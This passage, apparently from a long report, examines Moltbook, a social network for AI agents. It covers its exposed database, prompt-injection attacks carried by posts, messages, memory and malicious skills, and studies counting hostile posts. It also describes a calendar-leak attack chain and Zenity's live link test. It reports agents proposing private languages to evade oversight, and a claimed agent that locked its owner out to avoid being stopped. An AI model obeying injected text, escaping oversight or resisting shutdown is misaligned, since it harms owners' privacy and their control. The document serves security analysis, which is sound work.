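Schlicht said an AI had written all of Moltbook's code, based on his "vision for the technical architecture". Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, told Reuters that the fault was a classic result of vibe coding, in which people move fast and often forget the basics of security. Wiz reported that it often finds secret keys in the public code of vibe-coded sites. It added that AI tools did not yet handle access controls for developers, so a person should check the settings.

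Wiz traced the Moltbook fault to a single setting. That setting explains how strangers got in, but the consequences were worse because Moltbook stored the keys in readable form and had no safe way to replace them. The repair took several rounds, and Wiz, not Moltbook, found the tables and permissions that the early fixes had missed.

Developers can make these mistakes without AI. O'Reilly told 404 Media that new developers and even some big companies use Supabase, partly because they can set it up through menus instead of writing database commands. Two such commands would have protected the agents' keys, but someone who has never needed to write one may not know they are missing. In an earlier interview about the assistant software, O'Reilly said that similar mistakes, such as badly configured logins and exposed administrator pages, had existed as long as the web, and that experienced developers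 overlooked them too.

Neither O'Reilly nor Wiz says how often sites written by people have this fault, so their accounts don't establish that AI-written sites have it more often. Wiz has seen the pattern repeatedly, but a security company that investigates vibe-coded sites will find many faults in them. A fair test would compare sites written mainly by AI with sites of similar size written mainly by people, all using the same kind of database, and count how many in each group leave private tables open.

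It is also unclear what Schlicht asked the AI to do. The model may have left out the rules even though it was asked for a secure site, or nobody may have mentioned security. Either way, a person who knew Supabase could have caught the mistake before the launch by requesting the table of agents with the public key, as Wiz did. Wiz also suggested that AI coding tools should turn on row-level security by default. A developer who forgot to write the rules would then have a site that didn't work, and would notice the problem much sooner than if the site worked without them.

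## Attacks carried by posts, messages and skills

An attacker could reach other people's agents by publishing a post, without using the exposed database tables that Moltbook closed within hours. Anyone with an account could post, and agents would fetch the post on their next visit. The main danger is prompt injection, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* defines as content written so that a model treats it as instructions or lets it override its task.

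### Why a forum for agents is riskier than one for people

A model reads strangers' posts in the same context as its owner's instructions and has to infer from labels and wording which parts to follow, whereas a person reading a forum knows that a request there came from a stranger. Companies train their models to put the owner's instructions first, which makes a model less likely to obey a stranger but doesn't rule it out.

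The harm an agent can do by obeying an attacker's instructions depends on what it has access to. Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that the OpenClaw software combined all three. An agent without access to private data could still post spam for an attacker, but it couldn't reveal its owner's emails.

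An assistant that reads its owner's inbox already has all three, because anyone can send an email. Moltbook added a steady supply of text from strangers, much of it addressed to agents. Many agents also run on the same few models with the same default files, so an attack that works on one may work on many others.

### From a post to an unwanted action

Suppose someone posts a tip about calendars in m/todayilearned and ends it by asking every agent that reads it to reply with its owner's next appointment. An agent that obeys might reply that its owner is seeing the dentist on Thursday. Several steps have to succeed for the attack to work.

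| Step | What could stop the attack there |
|---|---|
| The attacker submits the post | a filter on Moltbook for instructions aimed at agents |
| The agent fetches the post | a feed that happens to show other posts |
| The post enters the model's context | software that removes suspicious text first |
| The model decides whether to follow the request | training to ignore instructions in fetched text |
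| The agent opens the calendar | a session without access to the calendar |
| The agent submits its reply | the owner's approval, or a check for private details |

Moltbook's arithmetic puzzle wouldn't help, because a tricked agent would solve it as usual. Filters and training both depend on recognising the attack, so a new wording might get past them. O'Reilly says in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* that "every useful capability is also an attack surface," so removing access to the calendar is more dependable but makes the assistant less useful.

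The agent may also take the unwanted action much later. Palo Alto Networks considered an agent's persistent memory a fourth risk, because an attacker could plant several harmless-looking pieces of text that form an instruction only when the agent combines them in its notes. In the example, the agent could save a note about replying to calendar posts and act on it weeks after Moltbook had deleted the original post.

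Private messages give attackers a more direct route to an agent. Tenable reports that an owner had to approve a conversation before it could start, but someone with a leaked API key could pose as an agent the owner had already approved.

Moltbook's own instructions are another possible route for an attack. Anyone able to change the heartbeat file that agents fetched on each visit could have instructed all of them at once, without disguising the instructions as a post. There is no known case of this.

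### How common hostile posts were

The earliest estimate comes from the *Risk Assessment Report* by Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Simula research institutes in Oslo. They collected 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found that 506, or 2.6%, contained instructions meant to manipulate agents. Their methods section doesn't list the text patterns they searched for. A few accounts wrote much of the hostile material. One account, named after Adolf Hitler, wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained commands for Moltbook's API and 18 of the 21 comments that matched patterns of manipulation. Riegler says in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave this way.

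The 2.6% also depends on how much of one spam campaign Riegler and Gautam happened to collect. *When Agents Talk* counted 1,884 posts in the campaign of cheerful greetings with hidden instructions, which ran on 31 January. Moltbook's counter showed about 44,000 posts at the time, so the campaign made up roughly 4.3% of all posts. Riegler and Gautam's data included only 60 posts by thehackerman, one of the two accounts behind it.

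In the later version of the Simula archive, Gautam and colleagues searched 2.6 million posts made up to 14 April for 11 patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. They found 9,247 matches from 1,746 agents, or 0.35% of posts. The share is lower partly because cryptocurrency posts had filled the site. But even if none of the matches were about cryptocurrency, they would make up only about 1% of the other posts.

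Some of the 11 patterns also match harmless text. One matches a type of command that agents use for ordinary requests to Moltbook, so a bug report that quotes such a command would count as an attack. A warning that quotes an attack would also count as one. An attack in plain, polite English might match none of the patterns. Gautam and colleagues didn't measure how often their labels were right.

Zhang and colleagues searched posts and comments up to 5 February for patterns of seven types of attack and found 15,915 instances. They describe this as about 4% of all content, but their totals give 3.3%. They classed only 3.7% of the attacks as prompt injection and 61.5% as "API injection". Gautam and colleagues count commands for Moltbook's API as prompt injection, so the 3.7% figure is small mostly because of how Zhang and colleagues divided their categories.

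For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs had a language model classify 228,684 posts published up to 13 February. The model labelled 18.28% of them harmful, but most of these were manipulative (12.88% of all posts) or toxic (3.7%). Only 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious, a category that includes scams, credential theft and harmful commands. A cybersecurity expert reviewed the malicious posts by hand. The company warns that the manipulative category may include too much, and its reviewers disagreed with the model most often on that category.

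Software then grouped the malicious posts into 74 classes by similarity of meaning. This number depends on the software's settings, so attackers didn't necessarily use 74 different techniques. The largest class, a scam involving automated trading signals, had about 207 posts from two accounts. The second largest consisted of false predictions that civilisation would collapse, which may mislead readers but aren't attacks on an agent's tools or data. Another class had about 112 posts with cryptocurrency scam links, each from a different account. That pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that one operator ran many accounts.

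Other malicious posts were aimed more clearly at agents. Some asked for API keys, and some told agents to install a skill from an unknown website or run an unexplained command. Others offered cheap or free access to a model through the attacker's own server. An agent that accepted would send all its prompts through that server, where the attacker could read them and change the model's answers.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured something much broader. They searched 39,026 posts for words and phrases that can introduce an instruction, such as "do", "use", "should" and "how to". They called a post "action-inducing" if it contained at least one of these, and 7,173 posts (18.4%) did. "You should back up your notes" would count. They didn't try to identify harmful intent, and most of these posts need not be hostile. The share is close to the 18.28% in *When Agents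 Talk* only by coincidence.

Two other papers give high figures. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi and colleagues put adversarial content at 12.8% of posts from the first 12 days. *Form Without Function* labels 27.6% of posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, but its labels have the problems described earlier.

| Study | Data up to | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Gautam | 31 January | posts with instructions aimed at agents | 2.6% |
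| Zhang and colleagues | 5 February | posts and comments matching seven types of attack | 3.3% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 13 February | malicious posts | 1.48% |
| *When Agents Talk* | 13 February | toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% |
| Manik and Wang | not given | posts with at least one instruction word | 18.4% |
| Gautam and colleagues | 14 April | posts matching 11 injection patterns | 0.35% |

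These figures can't show whether Moltbook became more or less dangerous, because the studies would classify the same posts differently. Manik and Wang would count a friendly tip about backups, while the other studies probably wouldn't. A post that threatens agents with doom unless they join a church could count as manipulative in *When Agents Talk* without matching any of the 11 injection patterns.

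The lower figures are closer to the rate of real attempts to misuse agents, but even those are high for an automated reader. An agent that fetches 25 posts on each of six daily visits reads 150 posts a day. If attacks were spread evenly, it would encounter about four a day at the January rate of 2.6%, and about one every two days at 0.35%.

Comments add to this exposure. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 19.9% of malicious replies were under posts also labelled malicious, so an agent could come across an attack while reading a discussion of something harmless. Two of the first three replies to the Tenable researcher's post in m/general asked the reader to run a command.

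### Whether agents obeyed

No study has measured what share of the agents that read a hostile instruction on Moltbook followed it. Manik and Wang had no data on what agents did after reading a post, and 10a Labs didn't try to measure whether attacks succeeded. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but they counted attempts rather than results.

Zenity Labs, a security company, came closest to a live test in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Its researchers published posts designed to make agents open a harmless link to a website the company controlled. In less than a week, the website received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries.

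This is good evidence that posts could lead many agents to do something outside Moltbook. The share of agents that obeyed is unknown, because nobody knows how many read the posts and ignored the link. The number of addresses is also an imperfect count of agents, since one agent can use several addresses, several agents can share one, and people or search engines may have opened the public link too. In its conclusion, the company refers to "hundreds" of agents.

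Opening a link is also fairly normal for an assistant reading a forum. An agent that opens one might still refuse to send money or reveal a password. When Zenity Labs tested posts on its own agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, the agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and skipped or downvoted posts that looked like spam.

The Tenable researcher tried to get agents to run a command and to share information about their computers, and reported "minimal success". Some agents revealed their owners' first names and hobbies. The researcher saw no sign that attackers were taking over agents in large numbers, but was one person with a few accounts and could easily have missed such attacks.

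Agents could also leak secrets without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found 572 pieces of text in posts and comments that looked like API keys. Some may have been made-up examples or keys that no longer worked.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the replies to attack posts. They found that 4.9% were compliant, 7.5% were defensive, 17.0% discussed the post as a philosophical idea, and most of the rest were neutral. These figures don't show how many agents followed the instructions, because an agent can write that it will follow an instruction and then do nothing, or follow it without replying.

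Attack posts had an average score of 309.3, compared with 51.3 for other posts. Scripts probably produced much of this difference, so the scores are poor evidence that agents liked the attacks, though Zhang and colleagues conclude that Moltbook rewarded them. The four highest-scoring posts had about 2.77 million points between them, which would be 56% of the attack posts' points even if all 15,915 attack instances were posts. Three of the four came from accounts behind the comment flood of 5 February. Another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system.

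Public data might support a better test. Zhang and colleagues describe a post in m/security with a hidden request for agents to reply with a code word and their username. Researchers could count the agents that did, though they wouldn't know how many had read the post. They could also check whether the greetings with hidden requests for upvotes received more votes than ordinary greetings from the same day, if they could first remove votes cast by scripts.

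### Whether agents warned one another

Manik and Wang sorted 5,712 comments by keywords and found that warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts. They call these warnings norm enforcement, because the agents seemed to discourage risky behaviour without a moderator. Most comments were neither warnings nor endorsements, and endorsements outnumbered warnings. Hostile replies were rare.

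The subject of the posts could also explain this result. Suppose an agent writes, "You should check a skill before installing it," and another replies, "Yes, unknown skills are risky." The post contains an instruction word and the reply contains a warning word, so the method would record norm enforcement even though the two agents agree. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but don't describe a statistical test. Reading a sample of the warnings would show how many were objections to the post above them.

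Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes a clearer case, in which an account attracted attention with an emotional story about its owner and included instructions for transferring cryptocurrency in its other posts. Some agents explained the scheme in the comments and told others not to process the posts. Zenity Labs couldn't verify whether any agent had sent money.

A warning like this protects only agents that read the comments before acting on the post. In the routine that Wilson and colleagues wrote, an agent fetches new posts first, so the attack could be in its context before it sees a warning. If the warning quotes the attack in full, it also exposes agents that never saw the original to the text.

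### Skills as a second route

An attacker who persuades someone to install a malicious skill has an easier task than one who hides an instruction in a post, because an agent is supposed to follow its skills. Any scripts in the skill also run with the agent's access to files and accounts. OpenClaw users share skills on ClawHub (formerly ClawdHub), a website that works much like an app store.

O'Reilly demonstrated the danger in January with a skill called "What Would Elon Do", described as a way to make decisions like Elon Musk. When someone used it, it displayed a message that they had been harmlessly hacked. He also used a script to add 4,000 downloads to the skill's public count, so that it looked popular and therefore safe. According to 404 Media, O'Reilly found Steinberger quick to respond and willing to work on fixes.

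The same month, Cisco's AI security team tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data to outsiders and injected instructions without the user's knowledge. The team criticised the lack of proper vetting for submitted skills. Because the test covered only one skill, it does not show how common malicious skills were.

VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that the security company Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub on 1 February and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi linked 335 of these to a single campaign. The skills typically told the user to download a file or run a script before starting, so the attack could succeed by fooling the owner even if the model did nothing wrong.

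Another security company, Snyk, found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7%, according to TechInformed. Such flaws are a different problem from malicious skills, because a well-meaning author can write a skill that handles passwords carelessly, and a malicious skill may have no such flaw.

In February, OpenClaw began sending every skill published on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. If VirusTotal has no earlier analysis of a skill, a language model reads its instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. VirusTotal checks them all again every day, in case a safe skill has become dangerous. OpenClaw also made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

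Its developers say this is "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language may not look like malware. To address this more directly, OpenClaw later worked with the chip company NVIDIA, and a scanner called SkillSpector now checks every ClawHub skill for hidden instructions. Each skill also comes with a card that describes its purpose and origin.

These checks cover only skills from ClawHub. An agent can bypass them by following a link in a Moltbook post to a skill on another website. O'Reilly advises reading a skill before installing it, checking who maintains it and running agents in isolated environments with only the access they need. OpenClaw has a sandbox for isolating untrusted code, but version 2.0, released in August, doesn't turn it on by default.

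## How opinion swung between alarm and dismissal

On 30 January 2026, some of the best-known people in technology described Moltbook as an early sign of machines overtaking humans. By 6 February, MIT Technology Review had called it "peak AI theater". Little of the evidence published in between showed whether agents or people had written the posts. Some commentators who seemed to change their minds had held both opinions from the start.

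### The first two days

On Friday 30 January, the only figures for Moltbook's size were the counts on its homepage. Holtz had not yet downloaded the posts, and nobody had reported the open database. Andrej Karpathy wrote on X that the site was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. A takeoff here means a period when AI improves too fast for people to keep up. He said people's assistants were organising themselves and discussing how to speak privately, and he shared a post calling for private spaces for agents. Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity", which Huamani explains as the point when AI could surpass human intelligence.

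*Welcome to Moltbook*, a survey by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes many more alarmed reactions from that weekend. Alex Reibman said in a post with 20 million views that the agents were starting to show "anti-human behavior". Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, thought a group of moderately capable AIs could radicalise itself and attempt something like Skynet. A claim spread that a Moltbook agent had sued a person in North Carolina for $100, citing unpaid labour and emotional distress. A prediction market then put the chance of such a lawsuit by the end of February at 64%.

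Speculators moved just as fast, and a cryptocurrency token called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise sped up after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on social media. Following an account isn't an endorsement, so the price mostly reflected attention. Another coin was named after Shellraiser, the self-declared leader of the agents. Its listed market value was $4.35 million when Scott Alexander looked, though he assumed the number was fake. Such values are easy to inflate because they are calculated by multiplying the latest price by the number of coins in existence, even if hardly anyone is trading.

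Anyone holding these coins gained from a more dramatic story. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who warned at the time that much of the material came from a part of the internet with strong incentives to fake things.

On Saturday 31 January, 404 Media reported the open database, and Harlan Stewart's doubts about the most alarming screenshots were already circulating. A careful reader therefore had good reason that weekend to distrust any single post.

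### Karpathy's "dumpster fire"

Press reports often present Karpathy as the leading example of someone who moved from alarm to dismissal. Huamani writes that he "later backtracked" and called the site a "dumpster fire". Futurism says he had begun to walk back his remarks. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2 February 2026) quotes Karpathy's warning after describing what Wiz had found in the database, which makes the warning look like a response to the leak.

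The dates don't fit this account. Ma quoted the same statement on 31 January and dated it to late on Friday the 30th, so Karpathy wrote it on the day his first remark was in the news, before anyone had reported the leak.

In his full statement, Karpathy defended himself against accusations that he had overhyped the site, but agreed that much of it was spam, scams and slop, that people had prompted or faked many posts to earn advertising money, and that language models had talked to each other before. He told people not to run the software on their own computers, and said he had run it in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared".

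He then argued that the network was still unprecedented because about 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, shared one lasting place to read and write. He thought people disagreed about Moltbook because some looked at the "current point" and others at the "current slope". He was unsure about a coordinated Skynet, but expected a security mess and possibly text viruses that spread between agents. He conceded that he might be overhyping what people saw that day, but added, "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

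This qualifies his first remark without retracting it. The weakest part is the figure of 150,000, which counted registered agents, and Holtz found the next morning that only 6,159 had written anything. The text viruses haven't clearly appeared either, since *Mind Viruses* concluded that probably no idea spread on Moltbook that way.

Press reports also dismissed the post Karpathy had shared more firmly than the evidence supports. Business Today's *Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as saying that a human pretending to be a bot wrote it, and Platformer called the screenshots fake. However, an agent named eudaemon_0 told Karpathy on X that it had written the post and that its owner could read all its messages. Alexander found that the owner had made the messaging app the agent was promoting. He interpreted the episode as an agent being too loyal to its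 human, perhaps with some direct human control.

The agent's claim proves little, because its owner could have typed that too. Either a person or a model could have written the post.

### From 2 to 6 February

On Monday 2 February, Wiz reported that 1.5 million agents had 17,000 owners. Roytburg took this to mean that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all". That doesn't follow, because the number of accounts per owner doesn't show what each account did without being told.

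Before the Wiz report, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had raised a different alarm, calling OpenClaw "a weaponized aerosol". He warned of "CTD", or chatbot transmitted disease, in which an infected machine could compromise any password its owner typed. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel explained to him that ordinary protections would not help because an agent acts as the user and can access everything the user can, whereas an operating system normally keeps one application from accessing another's data.

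Marcus's argument depends only on agents having broad access and sometimes following a stranger's instructions, not on what the agents want. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing of substance was happening, because an agent has to be able to act in order to leak a password.

On 3 February, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at a Cisco conference that Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Altman was not neutral, since OpenClaw's creator announced a move to OpenAI eleven days later. Still, his distinction has held up fairly well, as most agents soon stopped using Moltbook, while new versions of OpenClaw were still coming out in August.

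The harshest judgements came after MIT Technology Review published its "peak AI theater" article on 6 February. On 12 February, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 wrote that "Everything about Moltbook is hype." Renstrom (2026) made a similar criticism on 17 February in *Moltbook wants you to believe its AI acts independently. It doesn't*. In early March, Schneier quoted MIT Technology Review's description of the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy".

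### What the alarm took for granted

Alarmed readers inferred what agents wanted from the agents' posts. When an agent wrote that it would like a channel humans couldn't read, these readers concluded that it wanted to escape supervision, and then that it would try. Even if a model wrote the post with no prompting, those conclusions follow only if posts reflect something lasting in the agent that also guides its actions elsewhere.

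There were early reasons to doubt this. In a post the survey reproduces, one owner told Mowshowitz's readers that his agent had described a conversation with "its human" that never took place. Alexander found an agent that thanked another for a new workflow and said it used to spend weeks debating software architecture. The assistants had existed for only a few weeks, and no model then could think about one problem for weeks.

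Other posts described real events. When an agent called Emma told a story from the previous year, other agents suspected it of making the story up. But Alexander found a Reddit comment from eight months earlier that told the same story and named the assistant. The comment was older than the OpenClaw software, and he couldn't work out whether the agent had kept the memory or its owner had suggested the post.

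*Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, Alexander's second essay on the site, proposes a way to test for something like a wish without settling whether agents are conscious. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. The next day its owner tells it to make money and lets it choose between another such site and an online shop. If agents that had complained chose the shop more often than agents that hadn't, the complaints would help predict later behaviour.

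Researchers could run this test with copies of one agent. They would also need to vary whether the complaint stays in the agent's notes, because a model that reads its own complaint may just continue in character. Alexander would probably count that as a real effect too, but it would be shallower, because an owner could remove it by deleting a line from a file.

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that for many purposes it doesn't matter whether AIs really have goals, only whether they act as if they do. This is a better argument, but agents on Moltbook acted mostly by writing. An agent that writes rebellious posts may still file its owner's invoices as asked, so judging how it acts would also require looking at what it does with its other tools.

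Much of the alarm seems to have come from how the posts read. The blogger Matt Glassman wrote that ChatGPT had never felt like a conscious soul trapped in a machine, but that Moltbook posts felt "very much that way". His views on AI had changed significantly over the month, but he admitted he couldn't tell whether a given post was performance art or a person's work. The AI researcher Dhruv Batra told Fortune that he kept seeing people find intention in things with mechanical explanations. Fortune compares Moltbook with a scare in 2017, when two Facebook bots drifted from ordinary English, though it adds that the cause was almost certainly different.

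### What the dismissal took for granted

People who dismissed Moltbook were right that humans prompted agents, faked screenshots and registered many accounts, and that models imitate their training data. But "nothing happened here" doesn't follow from any of these facts without further assumptions.

An agent's actions count even when someone asked for them. If an owner tells an agent to clear an inbox and it deletes the wrong emails, the emails are still gone. Dismissing actions because they were prompted would also rule out everything useful an assistant does. Prompting does matter a great deal to whether an agent came up with an idea by itself, but the answer depends on the prompt. An owner who writes "start a religion" has supplied the idea, while one who writes "go viral" has left the model to choose between a religion, a joke and a scam.

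Alexander searched X for owners who had revealed their prompts. He found three, plus an agent that discussed its prompt instead of following it. Most of the prompts amounted to "go viral" or "be crazy". Four cases are too few to generalise from, as he points out, and the owners of the most striking agents may have had reasons to keep their prompts private.

The argument from training data depends on a difference between imitating something and doing it. Alexander's counterexample is a chatbot that plays a helpful assistant and produces a pasta recipe. If the recipe works, it doesn't matter that the helpfulness was a performance. Likewise, a model has written a program if it pretends to write one and the result runs.

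Alexander imagines a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. If the man recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, it makes little difference whether he is still playing, but if he only shouts at visitors, he is an actor. An agent that announces a new religion could be in either position, and the way to tell is to see whether anyone follows the religion.

People who dismissed Moltbook because some posts were fake were generalising from posts that spread because they were shocking. Alarmed readers had made the same mistake when they took the famous posts as typical. Mowshowitz concluded that most of what happened on the site was real, but that the more widely a post spread, the more likely it was to be fake in some sense.

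Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 combines several of these arguments, noting that one person can register many agents and that people can pose as agents. Both points are correct, but they don't show that everything on the site was hype.

Another objection was that researchers had already seen similar behavior. Platformer describes a 2023 project by Stanford and Google in which 25 agents played characters in a small town. In a later project called Act I, bots attempted a revolution, had second thoughts and tried to cover up the evidence. Mowshowitz accepted that this made Moltbook unsurprising to a few specialists, including himself, but thought its scale and disorder still made it a valuable experiment.

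Some later evidence counts against the strongest dismissals. In a peer-reviewed study published in October 2026, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, some to save tokens and others to evade oversight. The proposals therefore went well beyond the few screenshots that caused the scare, though little is still known about who prompted them.

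### One rogue agent, three readings

Commentators could read even a single incident in incompatible ways. An agent called SamAltman spammed hundreds of posts, telling other agents to save water by writing less. Its owner said on X that he had given it the goal "save the environment", that it had locked him out of his accounts when he tried to stop it, and that a friend had to unplug the Raspberry Pi it ran on. A screenshot showed the agent announcing on Moltbook that it had removed its owner's access.

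Kat Woods, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought the story looked real, although she was still trying to find out whether it was a hoax. She pointed out that models had behaved similarly in safety tests, and saw it as the kind of failure safety researchers had predicted. Alexander thought there was "no way" it was true, because it required far more skill than any other such agent had shown, and because hardly anyone would give an assistant that goal. Mowshowitz guessed that the owner had set it up as a joke that got out of hand.

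All three had the same evidence. The spam was public, but the only evidence for the lockout was the owner's word and a screenshot. Woods relied on what models could do in a laboratory, and Alexander on what agents had done so far on Moltbook. Both are reasonable starting points, but neither is much evidence about this particular machine. Its login records and the agent's session log could probably have shown whether the lockout happened.

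### Those who held both views

Simon Willison's opinion only appears to have swung. On 30 January he called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet, and on 2 February the New York Times quoted him as saying that "Most of it is complete slop". But in his January post he had already described much of the content as the expected science-fiction slop. He had also praised the useful technical posts and named this kind of software as his pick for the most likely cause of a disaster like that of the space shuttle Challenger.

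In the New York Times, Willison also saw the bots as evidence that agents had become significantly more powerful in recent months and that people wanted such assistants. This is compatible with finding the posts dull, since even a dull post about consciousness requires software that can register an account, follow a page of instructions and come back by itself hours later. He recalls that during fact-checking, the newspaper described him as "intrigued" by the bots' science-fiction talk. He asked for "entertained" instead, because he had seen this kind of thing in earlier projects.

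By 31 January, Ethan Mollick had written that Moltbook was giving many AIs a "shared fictional context", and that it would be hard to separate real events from role-play. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more excited. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) called the site a "wright brothers demo", meaning a crude first version of something important. Earlier demonstrations had used tens or hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands. He spent most of the essay asking what would happen next, for example if agents could pay each other, hire people for tasks, or learn from a model trained on Moltbook. Those questions don't depend on whether the January posts were sincere.

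Alexander's two essays on Astral Codex Ten are the most careful attempt of that week to work out what was real. In the first, he called Moltbook "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". He argued that owners could not have dictated everything, because too many comments were arriving too quickly, but warned that a person might be behind any particularly interesting post. By the second essay, about three days later, he had read much more of the site and concluded that it was "not too real yet".

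His main reason was that the agents were much better at starting things than continuing them. They announced religions, political movements and websites, most of which attracted nobody except the agent that had started them. He linked this to the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about four hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes about half the time. Four hours is enough for a person to write a manifesto for a religion, but not to build a following.

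He cautioned that this could change, because time horizons were doubling about every five months, and that any change would be fast, since thousands of agents would try a new ability as soon as one could manage it. Some agents were also role-playing evil plots, and he didn't know whether they would stop if the plots became practical, or whether the unusual setting had weakened their safety training.

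The first caveat is hard to check on Moltbook. At the rate he gave, the horizon would have grown from four hours to about twelve by October. Large discussions on the site had barely deepened by then, but depth doesn't measure whether projects last. Most owners had also left, and some of the remaining agents may have been running on old models.

He also named a more specific test. Three agents were planning a strike for 1 March, and he said that even a small one would make him think of Moltbook as more real. Daily posts halved after that date, but Zerhoudi and colleagues link the fall to a redesign of the site's checklist. The planned strike was also a one-day switch from commercial models to open ones, which would not necessarily have reduced posting.

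### The purchase and the rest of the year

Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed sum. TechCrunch said in its headline that day that the site had gone viral "because of fake posts". Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had said before the deal that he didn't find Moltbook particularly interesting, though people sneaking in as bots amused him.

Meta's stated reason for buying Moltbook had little to do with the posts. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". Such a directory would let one person's agent find another's at any hour, for example to arrange a meeting or buy something. For that purpose, it matters more that each agent is tied to an identifiable owner than that it has original thoughts. Meta also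 hired the two founders, and companies often buy small firms mainly for their staff. The purchase is therefore only weak evidence against the charge that Moltbook was theatre, and no evidence that the agents had acted independently.

According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, the site claimed nearly 19,000 submolts by the time of the purchase. FutureParty reported that people could keep using Moltbook, but probably only for a limited time. It was still running in the autumn. Platformer had predicted on 2 February that it would not have much staying power, which proved right about its traffic.

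On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg announced a plan for a much larger network, made up of Meta's personal agents, called Muse. Meta had launched Muse in early September, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, about 48 times the number of human-verified agents Moltbook claimed in June. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as wanting "a large-scale Muse network as quickly as possible", because billions of agents working together could get more done for people and businesses. That goal is also one reason Meta doesn't charge everyone for Muse from the start.

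The plan resembles the directory that Meta praised in March, but Zuckerberg's quoted remarks don't mention Moltbook, so any direct link is a guess. The two networks would also have different purposes. More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average, whereas most Moltbook agents only had to write something.

The security warnings of February apply to Muse at least as much as they did to Moltbook. In its first weeks, Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger, Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site, and Meta had to fix a flaw that let attackers take over accounts. Yildirim notes it is unclear how the agents would work together or what data they would share. Zuckerberg said Muse was already "very compute intensive to run", so the cost of running it may limit the network before safety concerns do.

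Few commentators returned to the argument about Moltbook itself in the second half of the year, and researchers did most of the later work. De Marzo and colleagues revised their paper in October and still found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, now in more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the site was a few people's hoax. But scripts can produce such patterns too, so the result doesn't support the alarm about what agents wanted.

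In March, Schneier had already moved the question from autonomy to trust. He endorsed Juergen Nittner II's argument "The LOL WUT Theory", in which AI becomes easy for anyone to use, its output becomes too good to recognise as fake, and people then realise they can't trust anything they find online. Schneier saw Moltbook as a preview of this because readers could not tell who had written what. One of the blog's readers objected that people can still choose reliable sources, even if social media and comment sections fill up with AI text. In September, a commenter using Nittner's name wrote that his own feeds were filling with material that was hard to tell from reality, and that he wished he had been wrong.
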